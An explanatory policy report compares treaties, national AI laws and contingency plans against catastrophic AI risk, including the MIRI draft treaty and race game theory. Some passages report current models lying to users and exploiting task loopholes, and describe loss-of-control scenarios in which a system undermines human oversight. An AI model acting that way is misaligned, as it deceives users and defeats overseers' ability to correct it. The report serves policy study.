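# International law, regulation and government emergency planning against catastrophic technology risk

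## Treaties, regulation and contingency plans: what each can do

Governments limit the damage from dangerous technologies mainly through international law, national regulation and emergency planning. They have used these tools against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, industrial accidents and pandemics. Governments and researchers disagree about how far the same tools could constrain artificial intelligence (AI) and which of them deserves the most effort.

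A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, up to human extinction. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, consistent with the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and with a 2025 California AI law. A chemical plant explosion and a pandemic that kills millions can both meet that threshold, but an institution that copes well with the explosion may be useless against the pandemic.

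### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Much of the debate about AI concerns two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm done with a technology, for example when someone uses an AI system to learn how to build a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. The distinction matters to lawyers and planners because police can pursue a person who misuses AI, but in a loss of control the authorities would have to stop a piece of software.

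The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, sets a stricter test for loss of control, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

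The severity could also vary greatly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for such behaviour, draws on 130 earlier works to sort events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers failures too small to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. An emergency plan can help in the bounded case, but only prevention helps against the strict one.

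Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task) at a given time. The systems it covers change as the technology advances, which makes the term awkward to write into a statute. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, although since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished system can do.

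### Why courts, insurance and experience fall short

For most technologies, societies rely heavily on remedies that come after something has gone wrong. An injured customer sues the manufacturer, its insurer raises the premium, and engineers study the wreckage and change the design. Commercial flying became safer over decades in much the same way. These remedies are less effective when the harm is rare, global or irreversible.

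Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion a year. The company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has correspondingly little reason to spend money on safety. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Liability also depends on courts, which would not exist after human extinction, and on claimants being able to show who caused the harm. Showing this may be difficult with AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human oversight, particularly where several agents interact and nobody can tell when or how the failure began.

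Insurance works by pooling many independent losses. House fires are insurable because they happen every day, insurers have long records of them, and they rarely hit many policyholders at once. A global catastrophe hits most policyholders together and can exhaust the pool. If it has never happened before, insurers also have no record for calculating a premium.

People can learn from accidents only if the accidents are frequent enough to study and mild enough to survive. A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If the chance of an accident is the same every year, thirty years without one are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of nearly 10 percent. Apollo Research similarly argues that assurance that an advanced AI system will stay under control has to come in advance, because the absence of incidents so far does not provide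 it. Policymakers then face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The tools

A treaty is an agreement that binds, under international law, the states that join it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments also call such agreements "conventions", "charters", "agreements" or "protocols", and the name normally doesn't determine the legal effect. A protocol often adds specific duties to an earlier treaty that set only general aims, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did for the 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer.

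Soft law consists of declarations, standards and pledges that state expectations but are not legally binding, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. A document's legal status depends on whether the governments intended to create obligations, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty. Soft law is usually quicker to agree than a treaty, partly because it rarely needs a vote in parliament.

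National regulation consists of the rules a government makes for people and companies under its authority. A licence is permission a company must obtain before acting. A safety standard specifies how to build or run something, and becomes compulsory when a law requires it. Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious failures within a set time. California, for instance, gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislatures can also change liability law, including who must pay and what a claimant has to prove. An export control bans the sale of sensitive goods or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence for it. It mainly binds the country's own exporters, but is usually intended to restrict foreign buyers.

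A contingency plan sets out in advance who makes decisions in an emergency, what powers they have, and what they do. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues compare the preventive part to building codes for fire resistance and the rest to fire escapes. Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control over AI into detecting the event, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. They found in 2025 that nobody had set clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Plans for the most extreme cases include continuity of government, the arrangements for keeping a state's leadership and essential functions working through a catastrophe.

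### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty, sets the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first settle a text. An international conference can adopt it by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption does not commit any state to join. Some treaties then bind a state as soon as its representative signs. If a treaty requires ratification, signing shows that the state is willing to continue. In the meantime, the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join.

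A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. According to the United Nations guide, the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs to carry out the treaty. The treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly once a fixed number of states have ratified it. The parties must then carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty, but a rule in it can come to bind that state as custom, a general practice that states accept as law.

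States can also leave a treaty, and many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. Without one, a party may withdraw only if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice. The general remedies for a serious breach are modest. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, and if one state's breach radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may suspend its own obligations. Under a disarmament treaty, this would mean that the other parties could rearm if one cheated. Any stronger remedy has to be written into the treaty itself.

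The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had still not entered into force. It will do so about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU, which is not a Council member state, had ratified. The convention therefore needed at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Once it is in force, a party will be able to leave on little more than three months' notice.

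Even if it enters into force, the convention would reach companies only through national law, as treaties of this kind generally do. Each party must pass the measures needed to give effect to it and declare how it will deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will use its own AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The convention also leaves out much that bears on catastrophic risk. It does not cover national defence, so a state that ratified it could still build a frontier system for its armed forces. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

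### Four questions to ask of any tool

Four questions help compare treaties, regulations and contingency plans: whom they bind, how anyone notices a breach, what follows a breach, and how fast they act. The answers depend partly on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Enforcement is what governments or other parties do to someone who breaks a rule, from fines to sanctions to force.

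An industrial gas might damage crops downwind of the factories that release it, sometimes across a border. A government that wants to stop the releases might use any of the following.

| Tool | Whom it binds | How anyone notices a breach | What follows a breach | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning releases | States that ratify; factories only through those states' laws | National reports, measuring stations, inspections if the treaty allows them | Protest, trade restrictions, suspension of the treaty | Often years before it enters into force |
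| Soft law: a joint pledge to cut releases | No one legally | Published figures, journalists, campaigners | Damage to reputation | Weeks or months to agree |
| National regulation | Factory owners in that country | Inspectors, chimney monitors, compulsory reports of leaks | Fines, closure, compensation for farmers | Months or years to pass; a closure order may take a day |
| Export control on the equipment that makes the gas | Exporters in that country | Customs checks, audits of buyers | Penalties for the exporter; lost supplies for the buyer | Weeks or months once the legal powers exist |
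| Contingency plan for a large leak | Mainly officials and emergency services | Exercises beforehand, inquiries afterwards | Criticism, dismissal, sometimes prosecution | Hours, if someone raises the alarm |

National regulation works well here if the factories are at home. If they are across the border, the government depends on its neighbour to regulate them, and a treaty is the main way to oblige the neighbour to do so. Without on-site inspectors, the parties to a treaty may be able to establish that someone is releasing the gas but not which factory is responsible. The contingency plan does not reduce ordinary releases and is useful only when there is a large leak.

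The gas is also an easy case because instruments can detect it, the damage builds up slowly enough for a fine to change the owner's behaviour, and farmers can replant the next year. If a single release could kill millions within a day, most of the responses listed under "what follows a breach" would come too late to matter, and protection would depend almost entirely on noticing preparations for a release and acting before it happened.

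### Four positions on AI

People who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously disagree about which of these tools to rely on. Some want a binding treaty that limits AI development, and a few of them have drafted an agreement against building superintelligence. Others favor national regulation and shared technical standards, building on existing laws in the EU and some American states. A third group prefers voluntary commitments by AI companies, together with resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) and deterrence (threats that discourage a rival from taking a dangerous course). A fourth group wants governments to have plans and powers ready before an AI emergency. These positions overlap, and some people hold more than one.

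Much of the disagreement is about factual questions, and older technologies offer evidence on them. Advocates disagree about whether states will keep a promise to forgo a technology that offers military or commercial advantage, and whether outsiders could check that they were keeping it when the activity is computation inside a data centre. They also disagree about whether regulators can control an industry that understands its products better than they do, and whether companies will restrain themselves without a law. The remaining questions are whether plans for the worst case work when it arrives, and whether a government could still stop an AI system once an emergency had begun.

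## The case for a binding treaty that limits AI development

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They think that a single superintelligence, built too early in any country, could lead to human extinction, so they favour a ban in this case, though they accept that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They published the full treaty text in November 2025 and a conference version under the same title in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

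### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic if developers build it before they know how to control it. Engineers build a modern AI system with an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights or write chosen goals into them. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent it. If a system far more capable than its overseers failed in the same way, they might have no chance to correct it.

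Supporters of a treaty cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are only opinions, but the case for a treaty doesn't depend on certainty. Governments require the nuclear industry to take precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

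No state can remove this danger alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and ignored the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Competition also discourages caution, since a developer that spends six months testing a model gives its rivals six months to advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international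 work on the tools that such a slowdown would need. Any of these companies could slow down alone, so their leaders' support for a collective slowdown suggests that each fears losing ground to the others. Critics, however, suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms.

Treaty advocates conclude from these premises that the leading states must bind one another. Opponents often attack a different proposal, in which one country stops alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That is a reason to include China in a treaty, provided that China would comply with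 it.

### The race as a game between two states

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when a state would gain by keeping such a bargain. Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, with scores invented for illustration. Before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, each scores 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race. If only one races, it scores 10 and the other scores 2. A catastrophe takes 100 points from each state, whoever caused it, so each percentage point of risk lowers both expected scores by one point.

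| Risk with one racer / with two | Both hold back | One races: racer / rival | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 6 each | 9 / 1 | 3 each |
| 5% / 6% | 6 each | 5 / −3 | −1 each |
| 10% / 20% | 6 each | 0 / −8 | −15 each |

At the lowest risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 9 points by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although both would get 6 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise without penalties would not change this, because each state gains by breaking it. A treaty would have to penalize cheating by more than 3 points, or by more than 6 if inspectors caught only half of all cheating.

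With risks of 5 and 6 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, also called an assurance problem. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave and catch a hare. A state now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (6 against 5), but it still does better to race if its rival races (−1 against −3). With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. In this case, a treaty depends more on inspections that reassure each side than on heavy penalties.

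When the risks are 10 and 20 percent, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does (6 rather than 0, and −8 rather than −15). The two states would need hardly any enforcement between themselves, though a treaty could still help them deal with a third country that saw the danger differently.

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on what governments believe about the risk, and two governments may disagree. If one accepts the lowest estimate and the other the highest, the first will race while the second holds back. The sceptical government expects to score 9, and the worried one expects −8. A treaty between them would have to be strong enough to restrain the sceptical government, however worried the other was.

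*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy even when the risk is existential. Its argument is that a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so the harm doesn't affect which option a player should choose. In the table, this holds when a state's rival is already racing. Suppose the risk is 20 percent whether one state races or two. A state whose rival is racing gets −15 by joining in and −18 by holding back, so it races, and it would do so at any level of risk. If the rival holds back, however, the state gets 6 by holding back too and −10 by racing. The shared harm can trap states in a race that has begun, but it also gives them a strong reason to stop together.

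Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Suppose two evenly matched states are competing for a winner-takes-all prize and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If one pauses, the other does best to pause too when losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one races, the other does best to pause only when that ratio is at least about 8.9. With twice as much technological uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, the model can also predict that the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of winning.

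Roussel and colleagues model two governments that each act as a single rational player and choose only once. They expect that adding more countries would narrow the range of conditions that allow a pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. Still, Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern in a continuing race between two profit-seeking companies, and they think it might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, the companies can only race. At moderate risk they may race or pace themselves, and at high risk only pacing is stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

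Advocates of a race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that anything powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and that a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", which corresponds to the stag hunt above. Their argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains, because that person sees less danger in racing and may believe that the world is in the prisoner's dilemma.

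None of these models can show which game the American and Chinese governments think they are playing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weak, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

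### What the draft agreement would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets up a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries form its Executive Council and must agree on every decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its director-general can change a compute limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join the coalition, and the Council may later admit some of them as members.

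*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute limits but gives power to a global agency with a 15-seat council that decides mostly by majority vote. The two-power version would probably be easier to negotiate and amend, but its short-notice inspections of suspected sites also need its Council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory.

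The limits on training depend on compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), the draft bans all training.
- For further training of an existing model, known as post-training, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 FLOP and the ban, a developer must submit its code, data and expected compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
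- Below 10^22 FLOP, no approval is necessary.

These limits would stop the development of general-purpose AI rather than slow it down. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safer uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

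The draft also controls computer chips, because outsiders can't easily see what a data centre is computing. The rules cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in AI work and together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a smaller cluster would find it very hard to break the main ban. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and inspectors would check how the owners used them.

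Better algorithms could defeat these limits on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore restricts research into more powerful or efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would put some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. The prohibition extends to funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

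Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. Given credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyber-sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacking state would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended.

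A member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards, so leaving would not free it from the ban. The agreement has no end date. Its drafters would consider lifting the restrictions only after researchers had spent years solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think the halt could last for decades.

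Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch one possible path in six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. Their officials would then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. Next would come negotiations on limits, along with trials of inspection methods, and then the treaty. The last two stages would be research into making superintelligence safe and, if that research succeeds, building superintelligence.

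### An earlier draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, had already used the number 10^24. Both drafts borrow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and the later one also cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for outlawing a technology in advance.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
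|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | Training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Regulated from | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | Registration, monitored sites, tracking from the factory |
| Research | No general ban | Supervision or prohibition |
| Who runs it | An agency to be negotiated later | US-China council and technical body |
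| Response to a suspected project | Report to the Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Notice to withdraw | Six months | Twelve months, with surrender of chips |

Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, so it could become law without the United States or China and fail to restrain any major AI developer. It would account for better algorithms by reviewing the cap on computing power at least once a year and lowering it. This avoids banning research on algorithms, but repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary computers under the treaty. Unlike the later draft, it would also require states to test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run.

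### Lost benefits, a lost lead and leaked secrets

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They argue that existing models and specialised systems would remain available, but these would make up for only part of the lost benefits. A halt lasting decades might delay medical treatments that more capable general-purpose AI could have found, and the delay would be worthwhile only if people used the time to make superintelligence safer.

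Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could itself do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve alignment, while more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason to avoid relying on automation, but it doesn't show that human researchers would succeed without more advanced models to study.

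The United States would lose more than China by giving up its lead, which is one reason an American government might refuse. The drafters reply that a lead of months does not justify risking extinction. To protect secrets, the draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices from training sites and allows more automated checks at sensitive ones. However, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. A French or Indian company would therefore expose its data to two foreign governments, neither of which would owe the French or Indian government the same access.

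### Whether governments could ban research

A ban on AI research is harder to defend than a limit on hardware, because ideas are easy to copy and much of the knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but consider this one unavoidable. They note that since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. They also cite American controls on encryption, which the government classed as a military technology until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging, because strong encryption spread around the world despite the controls.

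The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A secret project that needed many of them, along with thousands of chips, would be hard to hide. The drafters admit that a few people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. A ban could probably slow the expensive research that has driven recent progress, but it could give much less assurance against a cheap breakthrough.

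Scher and colleagues also assume in their draft that existing models are safe to leave running. They judged in August 2025 that these models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today might have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The drafters accept that this would require more intrusive monitoring.

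### Authoritarian risk

A government that tracks chips, approves computations and monitors researchers' employment could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that a successful state project would give its controllers more domestic power than democratic checks could contain. The proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

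The treaty is preferable to the concentration of power it is meant to prevent if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If superintelligence is distant, the treaty's surveillance would still begin immediately, to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened. International control is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the controlling council has two members, one of them an authoritarian state.

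### Force against countries outside the treaty

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on this article to justify striking before anyone has built superintelligence, but training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Two powers can agree not to retaliate against each other for such strikes, but their treaty would not bind a third country, which would keep its right to defend itself.

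Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against technologies they fear. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that written conditions for using force would make such attacks rarer and more limited than if each government improvised. Katzke and Futerman's warning about pre-emptive attacks supports this argument, since an unrestrained race could also end in strikes on data centres.

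The threat of attack would work best against the countries that least need deterring. A small country without advanced chips could not easily build a frontier system, while bombing a nuclear-armed country such as Russia could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help prevent. Countries could also act on a false belief, as the United States and its allies did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The Executive Council would review each Protective Action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

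### Political will

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments were not worried enough to sign their agreement, and the 2026 version says the same. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) responds that political will is often missing until a crisis, near miss or surge of public support suddenly creates it.

By September 2026 fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence" while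 the Chinese one refers simply to AI, so the talks are about AI in general. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same time, the United States was tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

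These steps resemble parts of the first two stages in MIRI's plan, but none of them limits what either country may train. Their value depends on how much danger the two governments see. If each would rather hold back as long as the other does, as in a stag hunt, talks and an incident channel could help make both confident enough to do so. If each would rather race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, these steps would not stop the race, and a treaty would need penalties that neither government has yet offered to accept.

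## The case for national regulation and shared standards

A government does not need a rival's agreement to regulate companies on its own territory. It can already demand their documents, inspect their premises, fine them and, as a last resort, shut them down. People who favour national regulation want governments to use these powers on AI companies now, because no treaty limiting AI is in sight. They would begin with modest rules, tighten them as evidence comes in, and bring countries' rules closer until a treaty would mostly confirm what its members were already doing.

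National regulation is appealing largely because legislatures can correct their mistakes. A legislature can amend its own law by an ordinary vote, whereas changing a treaty usually requires its parties to consent again. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that contains all three.

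Shared standards can also acquire legal force later. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards that two United Nations agencies began in 1963, was voluntary for three decades. In 1995 a World Trade Organization agreement made it a benchmark. A country whose food rules follow Codex is presumed to comply with the agreement, and a country that wants stricter rules has to justify them scientifically. In 1998 the EU lost a dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. A common AI standard that enters a trade agreement may likewise limit how strict a cautious country can be, and scientific proof of danger may come late.

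### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that used less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

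Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks providers must address include loss of human control.

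A voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting these general duties. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, or satisfy the Commission by other means. Under the Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. By the time they release a model, they normally give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that judgement. The report also outlines how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so.

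The Code also sets the deadlines that the Act leaves open. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to companies on 24 August. The office has also opened a channel for people working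 with AI providers to report violations.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report on their tests of each new frontier model, and they may not punish employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

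New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring the two closer together. Beyond what California requires, the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
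|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision | Above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file a disclosure statement with the state |
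| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; from 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

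The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether above a set amount of compute. The EU law's duties start at ten times that amount, and those of the two state laws start at a hundred times. A developer using Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly 320 to reach the EU threshold within a year, and 3,200 to reach the states' threshold.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine under Article 101 would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue, while California's maximum for one violation would be about ten minutes' revenue. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but a company that wanted to ignore SB 53 would worry more about its reputation and lawsuits than about the fine.

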